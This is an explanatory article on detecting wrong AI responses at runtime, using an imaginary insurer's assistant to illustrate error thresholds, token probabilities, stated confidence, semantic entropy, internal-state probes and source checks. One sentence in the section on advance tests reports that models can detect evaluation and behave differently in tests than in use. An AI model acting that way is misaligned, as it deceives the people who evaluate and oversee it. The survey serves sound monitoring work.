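# Detecting wrong AI responses at runtime and testing AI systems on uses and environments nobody planned for

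## What counts as a wrong response and as an unforeseen use

Runtime error detection means estimating, while an AI system is in use, whether its latest response is wrong, so that someone can hold back or check the response before anyone relies on it. A related practice is testing a system on requests and conditions that its makers did not plan for. Today both mostly concern language models, which are programs that generate text in reply to text, and agents, which are language models that can use tools such as databases, web browsers and booking systems to carry out a task in several steps. Much of the older literature comes from machine learning in cars, aircraft and medical devices, where a wrong output can injure someone.

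### Why the errors are silent

When ordinary software fails, it often stops or displays an error message, such as one for a missing file. A language model that gets something wrong usually returns a well-formed paragraph in the same tone as a correct one.

Before release, testers can grade responses against answers that people have written in advance. Users typically have no such reference text when a response appears, as Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) point out in *UQLM*, which describes the open-source scoring package they built at the health company CVS Health. The wording of a response doesn't reliably show whether it is wrong either, since false content often looks plausible.

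Measures of a model's uncertainty are a better clue that a response is wrong than the model's wording. However, Pesaranghader and Li (2026), in *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models*, describe models that produce the same incorrect output consistently and with high certainty, and a check for uncertainty would miss these errors.

The consequences may also appear long after the response. If the assistant wrongly tells a customer in March that her home policy covers burst pipes, she may not find out until November, when a pipe bursts and a claims handler rejects her claim. By then the assistant may have given the same answer to hundreds of other people.

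### An insurer's assistant

An imaginary insurer sells home, motor and travel policies, and its customers ask its assistant 10,000 questions a day. All figures for this insurer are invented. The assistant is a language model that can read policy documents and customer records, open a claim, and book a visit from a damage assessor.

The insurer has a written list of permitted subjects: cover and limits under the customer's own policy, how to claim, the status of an open claim, premiums and payment dates, and changes of contact details. The assistant should refer questions on anything else, including tax, legal advice and other companies' products, to a member of staff. On a normal day it receives about 9,700 questions on permitted subjects and 300 on other subjects.

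### Three numbers behind "exceeds the error threshold"

Suppose the insurer's managers ask for an alarm whenever a response "exceeds the error threshold". That phrase could refer to any of three numbers, and the field offers little help in choosing between them. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) found that even the common terminology for monitoring AI systems in use is at an early stage.

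A response's loss is a number from 0 (right) to 1 (completely wrong), assigned by a grader, which may be a person, a program or another model. The insurer's graders give 0.2 to an answer that lacks some harmless detail, 0.6 to one that omits a condition that could cost the customer money, and 1 to a wrong amount, a wrong yes or no, a wrong action, or any answer on a forbidden subject. The scale is useful because many faulty answers are incomplete but contain nothing false. For example, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scored 14 points below its predecessor on one question-answering test for coding agents because it was more likely to omit key facts.

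The error threshold (ε) is the loss above which a single response counts as erroneous. The insurer sets it at 0.5, so that an answer counts if it omits a costly condition but not if it omits a harmless detail. Suppose claims handlers grade 1,000 randomly chosen responses and find 60 with a loss above 0.5. The base error rate (μ), the share of responses that are erroneous when the operator withholds none, is then about 6%, plus or minus 1.5 percentage points from sampling, or roughly 600 erroneous responses a day.

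Six percent is more than the insurer will accept. It sets a tolerated error rate (α) of 2%, meaning that at most 2% of the responses it delivers may be erroneous.

Neither ε nor α can trigger an alarm at runtime, because checking whether a response or a batch of responses has exceeded the limit requires a grader with the right answer. At runtime, the insurer can instead use a detector score, which a program computes without the right answer and which should be higher when the response is more likely to be wrong. The package from Bouchard and colleagues computes confidence scores from 0 to 1, in one variant by generating several responses to the same question and measuring how well they agree. An operator would subtract the confidence score from 1 to get a detector score. Detector scores primarily rank responses, so a score of 0.7 does not mean a 70% chance of error unless somebody has compared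 scores with graded outcomes and found that it does.

The cut-off (τ) is the detector score above which the system flags a response to signal that nobody should use it as it stands. The operator chooses the cut-off using a calibration set, a collection of labelled examples not used to train the model. Delivering only the responses that score at or below the cut-off is called selective prediction.

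| Number | What it limits | When anyone can tell that it is exceeded | The insurer's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error threshold (ε) | The loss of one response | After a grader has seen the right answer | 0.5 |
| Tolerated error rate (α) | The share of errors among delivered responses | After graders have worked through a sample | 2% |
| Cut-off (τ) | The detector score of one response | At once, at runtime | 0.7 |

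A detector can give a completely wrong response a score of 0.1, so it goes out without a flag, or give a good response a score of 0.9, so the customer waits unnecessarily. Because α describes a batch of responses, no single response can exceed it.

The three numbers also depend on different decisions. If the insurer raised ε from 0.5 to 0.7, answers with a loss of 0.6 would no longer count as errors. If 200 of the 600 daily errors were of that kind, the base error rate would fall from 6% to 4%, though no answer had improved. A supplier that has to meet a contractual limit might therefore prefer a higher ε. Raising τ doesn't change the base error rate, but it lets more of the errors through.

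Suppose a cut-off of 0.7 flags 1,000 responses a day. The insurer tolerates 180 errors among the 9,000 that remain, so the flagged responses must include at least 420 of the day's 600 errors. The cut-off also holds up as many as 580 good answers. Only measurement can show whether any detector sorts responses that well, since it doesn't follow from the definitions.

### Kinds of error

The usual term for a language model's mistakes, "hallucination", is too broad. Pesaranghader and Li use it for output that is factually incorrect, semantically inconsistent, or unsupported either by the context the model received or by real-world knowledge. These are separate problems for anyone building a check, because the evidence for each is in a different place.

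A false fact is a statement that does not match the world. If the assistant gives the wrong opening hours for the claims line, anyone with the correct hours can see the mistake. An answer is unsupported by its source when the document it should be based on does not back it up. If the assistant tells a customer that her policy covers bicycles up to £1,000 and the policy never mentions bicycles, the answer is unsupported even if a clerk would have paid the claim. An answer can also match its source and still be false because the source is out of date, and comparing the answer with the document will not reveal the error.

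A wrong calculation can pass both a fact check and a source check. Suppose a customer has a loss of £2,400, and her policy has an excess of £250 (the part she pays herself) and a limit of £2,000. The policy says to subtract the excess first and then apply the limit, which gives £2,000. The assistant applies the limit first and gets £1,750. The excess and limit it quotes both match the policy, so only someone who redoes the calculation in the right order will notice the error.

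An assistant may take a wrong action even when its text contains no errors. For example, it may truthfully tell a customer that it has opened a claim, but have opened it on her motor policy when the damage was to her kitchen. To catch this, a check must read the claims database before an assessor goes to inspect the car.

The last kind of wrong response is a correct answer to a request the system should not have accepted. For example, a customer asks an insurer's assistant whether she must declare a claim payment on her tax return, and the assistant answers correctly. A grader with a tax handbook would set the loss at 0, but the insurer sets it at 1 because it does not want to give tax advice and would be responsible for the next such answer, which might be wrong. Graders need the list of permitted subjects, or they will record these cases as successes.

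Some responses are partly right and partly wrong. Pesaranghader and Li describe a model that correctly says a bank should reject a mortgage application, but cites a ratio of 0.7 as the limit instead of the guideline's 0.6. The loss is arguably 0 if the bank uses only the decision, but the error matters if the applicant receives the reasons or staff reuse them for the next application. The operator has to specify in the grading instructions how to count such responses, because two graders who each decide for themselves will produce different base error rates from the same responses.

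### How often the leading models are wrong

The best models of late 2026 still answer a fair number of hard factual questions wrongly. Artificial Analysis' benchmark *AA-Omniscience v1.1* covers fields such as law, health, business and software engineering, and allows models to decline to answer. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest score, with 79% of answers correct. Its net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, is 67, so it answered about 12% of all the questions wrongly. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, second in accuracy, had a hallucination rate of 59% when Artificial Analysis tested it in November. This rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right, which also include those it answered partially or not at all. Since Astra got less than 79% right, it must have answered at least 12% of all the questions wrongly,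 and possibly a good deal more. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, at its medium setting, has a rate of 4%, so it answered at most 4% of all the questions wrongly. These figures don't show how often the models are wrong in everyday use, because the questions are difficult, and in October Artificial Analysis (2026) removed those that had become too easy to distinguish between models.

A developer's own figures can be quite different, and they can change after publication. Fortune (2026) compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch post for the earlier GPT-6 Astra and found that the stated hallucination rate fell from 4.2% in the early afternoon to 2% by 5:20 p.m., while the rate for the model's predecessor fell from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers would reflect its best estimate of the available model's performance. The insurer can't take its base error rate from either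 source, because its customers ask about excesses and flood limits, its assistant can read the policy documents, and its graders apply their own ε. It has to grade a sample of its own assistant's responses.

### Unforeseen requests, conditions and environments

A use can be unforeseen because the request is of a new kind, because a familiar request arrives in changed conditions, or because an agent is acting in an environment that is new to it. A control that works for one of these cases may be useless for the others.

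Suppose a customer pastes in a letter from her neighbour's lawyer and asks the insurer's assistant to draft a reply. Nobody at the insurer foresaw this request, but the written list still determines how to handle it, provided the system can recognise that the request is not on the list. This is difficult when the request is ambiguous. For example, "My tree fell on next door's garage, what do I tell them?" may be a question about cover or a request for legal advice, and the customer may not know which.

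Whether a home policy pays for flood damage is one of the most ordinary questions the assistant receives. In one case, the insurer issues new policy wording in January with a lower flood limit, and the assistant keeps quoting the old one. In another, a storm hits and people ask the question on their phones in the street, many of them in a second language. A filter on subjects lets the question through both times because its subject is on the list, but the right answer has changed in the first case and the way people ask has changed in the second. Statisticians use the term distribution shift for a difference between the inputs a system was calibrated on and those it now receives.

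In the remaining case, the agent's environment changes. The insurer's booking tool used to hold each assessor's visit as a draft until a clerk confirmed it. After a software update, it sends the assessor immediately. The assistant issues the same command in reply to the same sort of question, but the effect is different. Reading the conversation will not reveal this, so someone has to run the assistant against the updated tool or watch what its commands do.

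Safety engineers call the conditions and uses for which a system is declared fit its operational design domain (ODD). They also distinguish out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which are unlike the training or calibration data, from out-of-model-scope (OMS) inputs, on which the particular model gives an unacceptable answer, whether or not the input looks unusual.

An assistant can respond correctly to a question nobody planned for and wrongly to one the insurer expected. Suppose that, of the 300 questions a day outside the insurer's list, the assistant correctly refers 200 to staff and answers the other 100 wrongly, each with a loss of 1. The other 500 of the day's 600 errors then concern subjects the insurer planned for, so a filter that caught every question outside the list would remove only one error in six.

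### Why advance tests and runtime checks are both necessary

A big advantage of advance testing is that testers can know the right answers, but it covers only the questions they choose. Rao and colleagues observe that evaluations before release mostly take place in controlled settings that cannot reproduce the variety of real use, and that a model's output typically varies even when the input stays the same. Suppose the assistant gets one common question wrong once in every 50 attempts. A tester who asks it once has a 98% chance of seeing a right answer, but if 200 customers ask it every day, about four of them will get a wrong one. Researchers have also found models that can detect when they are being evaluated, so models may behave differently in tests than in use.

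A runtime check avoids these objections because it examines the response the customer is about to read. But it runs without the right answer, so it can't be used to measure how many errors it misses. Only graded examples can show that a cut-off of 0.7 catches 420 errors a day rather than 200. A check that runs after an action may also be too late, for example when the assessor is already on the road. For such actions, the insurer needs to test the assistant in the new environment beforehand or make it wait for a clerk's approval.

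Each method also provides material for the other. Rao and colleagues recommend using what monitoring finds in system design and pre-release tests. If the insurer's staff read a week of flagged answers about the new flood wording, they will find test questions in customers' own words that nobody in the office would have thought of.

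## Warning signs in the model's own answers and internal states

A detector can score an answer using only the model, without a document or database to compare the answer with. The signals it can use depend on how much access the model's supplier gives. Most companies rent a language model through an API, which takes in text and returns text. Some APIs also return the probability of each word. To read the model's internal states, a company usually has to run the model on its own machines, which it can do only if the developer has published the weights (the numbers set in training).

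This greatly affects the choice of score. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Computer-Use Agents*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) compared scores for agents that click on things on a screen. They could compute 27 scores on four open models, but only eight on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

| Score | What the program computes | Access it needs | Extra cost per answer |
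|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | How expected the words of the answer were | Probability of each word | Almost none |
| Stated confidence | A percentage that the model writes on request | Text | A few more words |
| Agreement | How many repeated answers match | Text | One more answer per sample |
| Semantic entropy | How widely repeated answers spread over different meanings | Text | Often five to ten more answers, plus comparisons between them |
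| Probe | The output of a small classifier that reads internal states | Internal states, and usually graded examples | Milliseconds |

### Token probabilities

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next, and the system picks one. The product of these probabilities is the probability of the whole answer. Because that product shrinks as answers get longer, researchers usually average the logarithms instead, with a formula that Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2026) set out in *HalluGuard*:

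U = −(1/T) × Σ log p(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁, x)

Here x is the question, T is the number of tokens in the answer, and yₜ is the token at position t. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, U is 0.34. If the last token had a probability of only 0.1, U would be 0.88. A higher U means a less expected answer, so U can be used directly as a detector score. The model has already computed all the values needed to calculate it.

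A related measure is token entropy, which is high when the model spreads probability over many possible next tokens. *Absurd World* (2026), a test of reasoning in absurd versions of the real world, measured it on models from OpenAI and Google because those companies return token probabilities. Wrong answers often had higher average entropy than right ones.

These numbers can mislead because they measure how predictable the wording is. "Your excess is £250" and "You pay the first £250 yourself" mean the same thing, but the model splits probability between them, so it can look undecided when it has only one answer to give. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) reports that a model can also produce nonsense with low entropy. An honest "I don't know" has low entropy too, so the score doesn't separate it from a confident correct answer. On questions about citations, the signal was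 reversed, and wrong answers tended to look more confident than correct ones.

### Confidence that the model states

An operator can also prompt the model to end its answer with a probability, from 0 to 100, that the answer is correct. This works with any API. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that an agent can attach such a probability to every action it proposes, with little extra overhead.

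*A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes ways of asking a model for probabilities that are meant to reduce overconfidence. In one, the model lists several candidate answers with a probability for each. Another adds "none of the above" and requires the probabilities to sum to 1. Wang and Zhang also warn that a probability the model states may reflect a style of communication learned in training, and that it can change with the wording of the prompt.

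A small model's stated confidence is close to useless for telling which answers are more likely to be wrong, because it is nearly the same for almost every answer. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion parameters (the usual measure of a model's size) state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong.

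Larger models do better, though not all of them. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) put 200 four-option questions to 15 models, three times each, and asked for a probability with every answer. It used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). A wrong answer given with 90% confidence scores 0.81, and a right one scores 0.01. Guessing at random and always stating 25% gives an expected score of 0.1875.

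Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question (0.105). Five of the 15 models did worse than the random guesser. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worst, at 0.367, although it was among Google's newest models in the test. Almost all of its stated probabilities were near 25% or between 80% and 100%.

These results are encouraging for the best models, but the Brier score also improves when a model gets more answers right, so it isn't a pure measure of self-knowledge. Also, a quarter of the questions were about things no model could know, such as the colour of a kiosk in Madrid on a particular day, and an insurer's customers rarely ask such questions. Anthropic and Google have since released stronger models, which may behave differently.

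### Agreement between repeated answers

The same question can produce different answers because the system usually picks tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities. A program can ask the question several times and count how often each answer appears, a method researchers call self-consistency. If the insurer's assistant gives an excess of £250 in four samples out of five and £500 in the other, the most common answer has a vote share of 0.8, and the detector score is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2.

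Counting votes works for amounts and for yes-or-no answers. For free text, a program can measure how similar each pair of answers is and average the results. Wang and Zhang also tested methods that reword the question between samples, which can expose an answer that depends on the exact wording.

Each sample requires one full generation, so at five samples per question, the insurer would run 50,000 generations a day to check 10,000 answers. For an agent, the program has to compare proposed actions before any of them runs, because letting the assistant act five times would leave the customer with five claims.

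Several methods combine agreement with the model's stated confidence. Wang and Zhang describe one that gives a weight of 0.7 to agreement and 0.3 to the model's rating of its own answer as correct, incorrect or not sure. They compared 24 text-only methods on four models, including GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2. No method was best under all conditions, but the combined methods did well under most.

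### Semantic entropy, step by step

Semantic entropy is the best-known way to measure agreement among free-text answers. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues designed it to count only differences in meaning, not wording (*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, 2024).

Suppose a customer asks whether her policy covers a phone stolen from her car. The program first samples ten answers. Six mean yes, three mean no, and one means yes, but only if she locked the car.

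Next the program groups the answers by meaning, putting two answers together if each implies the other. "Yes, if the car was locked" and a plain "yes" go in separate groups, because the first doesn't imply the second. Farquhar and colleagues used another language model, GPT-3.5, to judge whether one answer implies another. The program compares each new answer with one member of every existing group, in both directions. Ten answers with the same meaning take 18 such judgements, and ten different ones take up to 90.

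The groups contain 6, 3 and 1 answers, so their shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The last step is to compute the entropy:

SE = −Σ p ln p = 0.6 × 0.511 + 0.3 × 1.204 + 0.1 × 2.303 ≈ 0.90

Semantic entropy is measured here in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. Ten answers with ten different meanings give 2.30 nats, the maximum for ten samples, and ten answers with the same meaning give 0. This version, called discrete semantic entropy, needs only the text of the answers. The standard version weights the answers by their token probabilities, and Farquhar and colleagues found that the two performed about equally well.

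Researchers mostly compare detectors by their AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher detector score than a randomly chosen right one. Random guessing has an AUROC of 0.5 and a perfect detector has an AUROC of 1. Averaged over 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy reached 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy that ignored meaning. A method that shows the model several of its own answers and measures the probability that it calls the main one true reached 0.698, and a classifier trained on the model's internal states reached 0.687.

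The researchers tested open models from 2023 with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and the answers averaged 96 characters. They withheld the passages that contained the answers, because the models made too few mistakes to study when they had them. The insurer's assistant has the policy documents, so the errors it still makes may be of a different kind.

For longer texts, Farquhar and colleagues split each text into factual claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and sampled three new answers to every question. They tried this on 150 claims from GPT-4's biographies of 21 people, and it worked better than asking the model whether each claim was likely to be true. Grouping answers by meaning can raise false alarms. One model, asked when a broadcaster had launched its digital service, sometimes gave the full date and sometimes only the year. The program treated these as different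 meanings and flagged a correct answer.

*Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) describes a statistical estimator that needs 41% fewer samples on average for the same performance.

### Answers that are confidently wrong

Now suppose all ten samples give last year's flood limit. They form one group with a share of 1, and because the logarithm of 1 is 0, the semantic entropy is 0, the same as for ten correct answers. The method's main failure is that it cannot detect a wrong answer the model gives consistently. More samples would not help, and the vote share has the same problem.

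Farquhar and colleagues designed their method to detect answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. They excluded errors that a model repeats because it learned them from its training data.

How much this matters in practice depends on the questions. TruthfulQA is a set of questions about common misconceptions, which models tend to have learned from human writing. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), semantic entropy from five samples reached an AUROC of only 0.58 on TruthfulQA. Entropy averaged 0.115 nats for wrong answers and 0.060 for right ones, so both were close to zero. However, Badu (2026), in *Prediction of Prediction (PoP)*, measured an AUROC of 0.741 for five-sample semantic entropy on the same questions with Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta. Differences in models and grading may explain the gap, but its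 size is a good reason not to rely on published figures for a detector's performance.

In some confident errors, the right answer still had a substantial probability. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) examined nine open models with 0.8 to 72 billion parameters. In 16% to 47% of their wrong outputs, the right answer had a probability of at least 0.2 when the model committed to an answer. If ten new samples reached that point under the same conditions, at least one would take the path to the right answer about nine times out of ten, and the entropy across the samples would then be above zero.

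Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When the Wrong Key Wins*, look for the cause of a wrong answer in the question itself. In one example, a model has to choose whether Eric Clapton or Rod Stewart is the musician who recorded for Warner Bros. but had no association with the All-Stars. The second clue rules out Clapton, but the model picks him anyway, possibly because its training linked him more strongly with the record label. Their detector finds the keyword that most affects the choice between two candidate answers, removes it and asks the question again. Support for the other candidate tends to rise if the original answer was wrong, while the model tends to become undecided if it was right. The method reached an AUROC of 0.910 on questions about scientists where the model had shown that it knew the relevant facts.

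That restriction matters because removing a keyword can't help when the model has learned a falsehood, such as the old flood limit. Tong and colleagues recommend using outside evidence to detect those errors, and measures of uncertainty for answers that vary from one sample to the next.

### Probes that read internal states

As a language model processes a token, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, which researchers call a hidden state. A probe is a small classifier that takes one of these lists and estimates whether the answer is wrong. The simplest kind is linear:

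p = σ(w · h + b)

The probe multiplies each number in the hidden state h by a learned weight from w, adds up the results and a constant b, and uses the function σ to convert the sum to a number between 0 and 1. A sum of 2 becomes 0.88, and a sum of −2 becomes 0.12. Training the probe does not change the language model.

Running a probe takes little time compared with generating an answer. In *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (2026), probes took 1.3 to 6.7 milliseconds, while generating the answer took 4.3 seconds. Setting one up takes more work, because its performance depends on the layer and token it reads. *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* (2026) cites earlier work in which probes did much better on the tokens that contained the actual answer than on other tokens. As a quick approximation, it uses the last token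 of the first sentence, because models have often given their answer by then.

A probe can also run before the model has written anything. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) distinguishes this early scoring from scoring after the model has processed its answer. With an early score, the insurer could send a risky question straight to a member of staff and save the cost of generating an answer. But an early score can indicate only whether the model tends to get this sort of question wrong.

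Probes are usually trained on the model's own answers after someone has graded them, which produces a correctness probe. Grading is expensive for the insurer, whose 1,000 graded responses contain only 60 errors to learn from. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) avoids grading by training a probe to predict a question's semantic entropy from a single hidden state. On the open model Llama-2-7B, these probes detected errors better than correctness probes did, but less well than methods that require ten times as much computation. They also worked better than correctness probes on new tasks. But even a probe that predicts entropy perfectly would give a low score to a question that the model answers ten times with the same wrong answer.

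There is also evidence against probes. *Detection Without Correction* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026) compared them with plain token probabilities on 500 trivia questions and seven open models with up to 7 billion parameters. Token probabilities did better in all five models with at least 410 million parameters. For Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, their AUROC was 0.752, against 0.671 for the probe. (For Pythia-6.9B, the paper's abstract gives a gap of 0.157, but its table gives 0.101.) Roy and colleagues conclude that a probe's advantage is timing, because it can flag a likely error before the model generates its first token. They also tried to correct answers by pushing the hidden state in the direction the probe had found, but this corrected none of the wrong answers.

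### Combining entropy with a correctness probe

A correctness probe learns from answers that were actually wrong, including those the model would repeat ten times, so it might catch errors that entropy misses. Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*. They used four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and three sets of questions: general trivia (TriviaQA), biomedical questions (BioASQ) and medical exam questions (MedicalQA). On trivia, neither detector was best for every model:

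| Model | AUROC of semantic entropy | AUROC of the correctness probe |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.884 | 0.813 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.844 | 0.888 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.752 | 0.752 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.823 | 0.750 |

Qwen's result shows what Phillips and colleagues call the "confidently wrong" regime. Many of its answers, right and wrong alike, had almost zero semantic entropy, so no entropy cut-off could separate the right ones from the wrong ones. The probe's risk scores for these same answers varied widely and were often higher for the wrong ones.

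They then combined the two scores with a logistic regression, which learns a weight for each score. On average across the models, the combination improved error detection on all three question sets, and it usually kept the share of errors among delivered answers closer to the chosen target.

Adding the probe mattered most for strict error targets. When Ministral 8B answered biomedical questions with a target of 15% errors or lower, the entropy methods could hardly reach the target without withholding nearly every answer, and the actual error rate stayed well above it. With the probe added, the error rate followed the target more closely.

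The exception was MedicalQA, the hardest of the three sets, where adding the probe to semantic entropy did not reliably bring the error rate closer to its target. Phillips and colleagues think a correctness probe is harder to calibrate when the model is often wrong.

The lowest target the researchers tried was 5%, but the insurer wants 2%. All their questions had short answers, and they say that larger models may fail in other ways. Combining the probe with sampled entropy still requires generating the samples, although the probe itself takes almost no compute.

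### Flagging single words as the model writes

A customer who asks about a burst pipe may get a four-paragraph answer in which one amount is wrong. A single score for the whole response doesn't show where the error is. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) describes probes that score every token as the model produces it. The probes detect invented entities, such as names, dates and citations, which were chosen because an entity has a clear beginning and end in the text.

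To get training examples, Obeso and colleagues had open models write long, detailed answers to thousands of questions. Claude 4 Sonnet, with access to web search, then picked out the entities and marked each one as supported, not supported or lacking sufficient information. The researchers counted the last two as invented. These labels contain errors, which limits how good the probe can become. For the two main models, the training data contained about 25,000 labelled texts.

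The probe uses the linear formula above on the hidden state of each token, at a layer 95% of the way through the model. The difficulty lies in the labels. In "born in 2002", the whole phrase may carry the label "invented" although only the final digits are wrong. Training on each token separately would punish the probe for giving "born" a low score. The training loss (a penalty that training tries to minimise, unrelated to the loss of a response) therefore has two parts:

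L = (1 − ω) × Σ wᵢ BCE(yᵢ, pᵢ) + ω × Σ BCE(yₛ, max pᵢ)

Binary cross-entropy (BCE) is a penalty that grows as the probe's probability moves away from the label. The first sum runs over all tokens i, with ten times the weight on tokens inside an entity. The second runs over the labelled phrases s and uses only the highest score within each phrase, so it is called the span-max loss. If the probe gives the four tokens of an invented "born in 2002" scores of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, the token penalties add up to 6.3 before weighting, mostly from the harmless words, but the span-max penalty is only 0.1. During training ω rises from 0 to 1, so the probe learns from every token at first and gradually shifts to the highest-scoring token in each phrase.

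Obeso and colleagues also trained a stronger version with LoRA, which adds small trainable parts to the language model's own layers. LoRA can change what the model writes, but an extra penalty for departing from the original model's output kept the change very small at little cost in detection. For Llama-3.3-70B, the larger of the two main models, the results were:

| Test set | Semantic entropy (AUROC) | Linear probe (AUROC) | LoRA probe (AUROC) | LoRA probe: share of errors caught at 10% false alarms |
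|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact (long factual answers) | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 72% |
| HealthBench (long medical answers) | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 71% |
| TriviaQA (short answers) | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 95% |
| MATH (mathematical reasoning) | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 65% |

On the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, plain token entropy beat the linear probe on short answers, 0.94 to 0.92. This fits what Roy and colleagues found in small models. The probes' clearest advantage is on long answers.

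The last column is the most useful one for deciding whether to install such a probe. Suppose the insurer's assistant writes 1,000 names, dates and amounts, of which 60 are wrong. A probe that catches 72% of errors at a 10% false-alarm rate would flag 43 of the wrong ones and 94 of the right ones. More than two-thirds of the flags would be false, and the probe would miss 17 errors.

Obeso and colleagues also used the probe to stop answers midway. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, the system stopped as soon as any token scored above a cut-off and replaced the answer with something like "I don't know". Without the probe, Llama-3.3-70B attempted about 80% of the questions and got fewer than 30% of its attempts right. Lower cut-offs raised that accuracy, but reducing errors meaningfully also removed about half of the correct answers. The researchers call this trade-off impractical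 and the probes not reliable enough for production.

There are also many errors that Obeso and colleagues did not design the probe to detect, including answers that contradict a source document and false relations between real things. For example, an assistant might take a genuine £1,000 bicycle limit from another customer's policy. The amount exists, but the assistant has linked it to the wrong customer.

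### Newer single-pass and token-level detectors

Later work has tried to extract more information from the same pass through the model. Liang and Wang (2025), in *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, replaced the linear formula with a small neural network on Qwen2.5-7B. On long factual answers, the AUROC rose from 0.90 to 0.95, but the share of errors caught at a 10% false-alarm rate rose only from 69% to 70%, an improvement an operator would hardly notice. Their table also gives identical figures for AUROC and accuracy, which are different quantities, so at least one column is probably wrong.

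Badu's detector tracks how the hidden state changes from one layer to the next. On TruthfulQA, it reached an AUROC of 0.755 and added 1.2% to the running time, while five-sample semantic entropy reached 0.741 and added 400%. The time saving is convincing, but the 0.014 lead in AUROC could easily be chance because the test portion had only about 120 questions (15% of 817).

Reasoning errors are harder to locate than invented names. Min, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, trained separate small models to read a finished mathematical solution and mark the faulty tokens. These detectors need only the text, so they also work on closed models. Their F1 score combines the share of faulty tokens found with the share of marked tokens that are faulty, on a scale up to 100. On one set of problems, the smallest detector, with 0.6 billion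 parameters, scored 64, compared with 55 for QwQ-32B, a general reasoning model more than 50 times its size, and 71 for OpenAI's o4-mini. The solutions all came from GPT-4o-mini, now an old model, and the labels came from GPT-5 and o3.

*Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) monitors long chains of reasoning for hallucinations as the model produces them. It classified 78% of the chains correctly. *Features as Rewards* (2026) uses two probes, one to find where an entity begins and ends and another to detect whether the model invented it.

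### Evidence from the leading models

Most of the evidence for probes comes from small open models. The largest models in these experiments have 70 to 72 billion parameters, and none is among the leading models of late 2026. Customers of Anthropic, OpenAI or Google can't repeat the experiments on those companies' models, since they can't read the hidden states.

The companies that build the models can read the hidden states themselves. Google DeepMind's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) covers probes on a leading model. *OrigaMI* (2026), a paper on software for serving language models, cites it as the company's own report that it runs probes in the public version of Gemini. Those probes are used to detect misuse. Their use shows that reading hidden states is practical at that scale, but the insurer can't tell from it how well a probe would detect a wrong flood limit.

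An operator can partly get around the lack of access by having an open model read the closed model's answer and attaching the probe to the open one. When Obeso and colleagues ran their probes on text from other models, the AUROC was typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower. *Grounding Probes* (2026) builds a detector on this idea and checks answers from a set of models that includes two closed ones. Its F1, here on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.763 overall, but only about 0.40 for two models that were wrong roughly 10% of the time. When errors are rare, false alarms tend to make up a larger share of the flagged answers, and the insurer's error rate is even lower, at 6%.

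Scores that need only text have been measured directly on closed models that were recent in 2026. In tests by Kumar and colleagues, stated confidence reached an AUROC of 0.966 for Gemini 3.1 Pro's clicks on one set of screenshots. On a harder set, a variant of stated confidence was still the best method for Gemini, at 0.856, but a different method was best for the OpenAI and Anthropic models.

Kumar and colleagues also checked whether a ranking of detectors on one model holds for another. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. It averaged 0.705 between pairs of open-model tests but only 0.08 between open and closed models, so the best detector on an open model barely predicts which will be best on a closed one. They advise ranking the methods again on the model that will be in use. The insurer would do this by computing several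 scores on its own 1,000 graded answers.

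## Checking answers against documents, tools or a second model

If a model has learned last year's flood limit, its own signals may not reveal the mistake, but a program can find it by comparing the model's figure with the current policy. Checks like this use evidence from outside the model. They usually take longer than reading a probability, and each misses some errors.

| Check | What it catches | What it misses | Cost and delay |
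|---|---|---|---|
| Searching for evidence on each claim | False facts that a reliable source covers | Omissions, and errors in the sources | Several searches and model calls per claim |
| Comparing the answer with a source document | Statements the document doesn't support | Errors in the document, or the wrong document | One or more model calls |
| Running code or a query | Failures and wrong results on the data used | Mistakes that this data doesn't expose | Usually short, but actions need a safe copy of the system |
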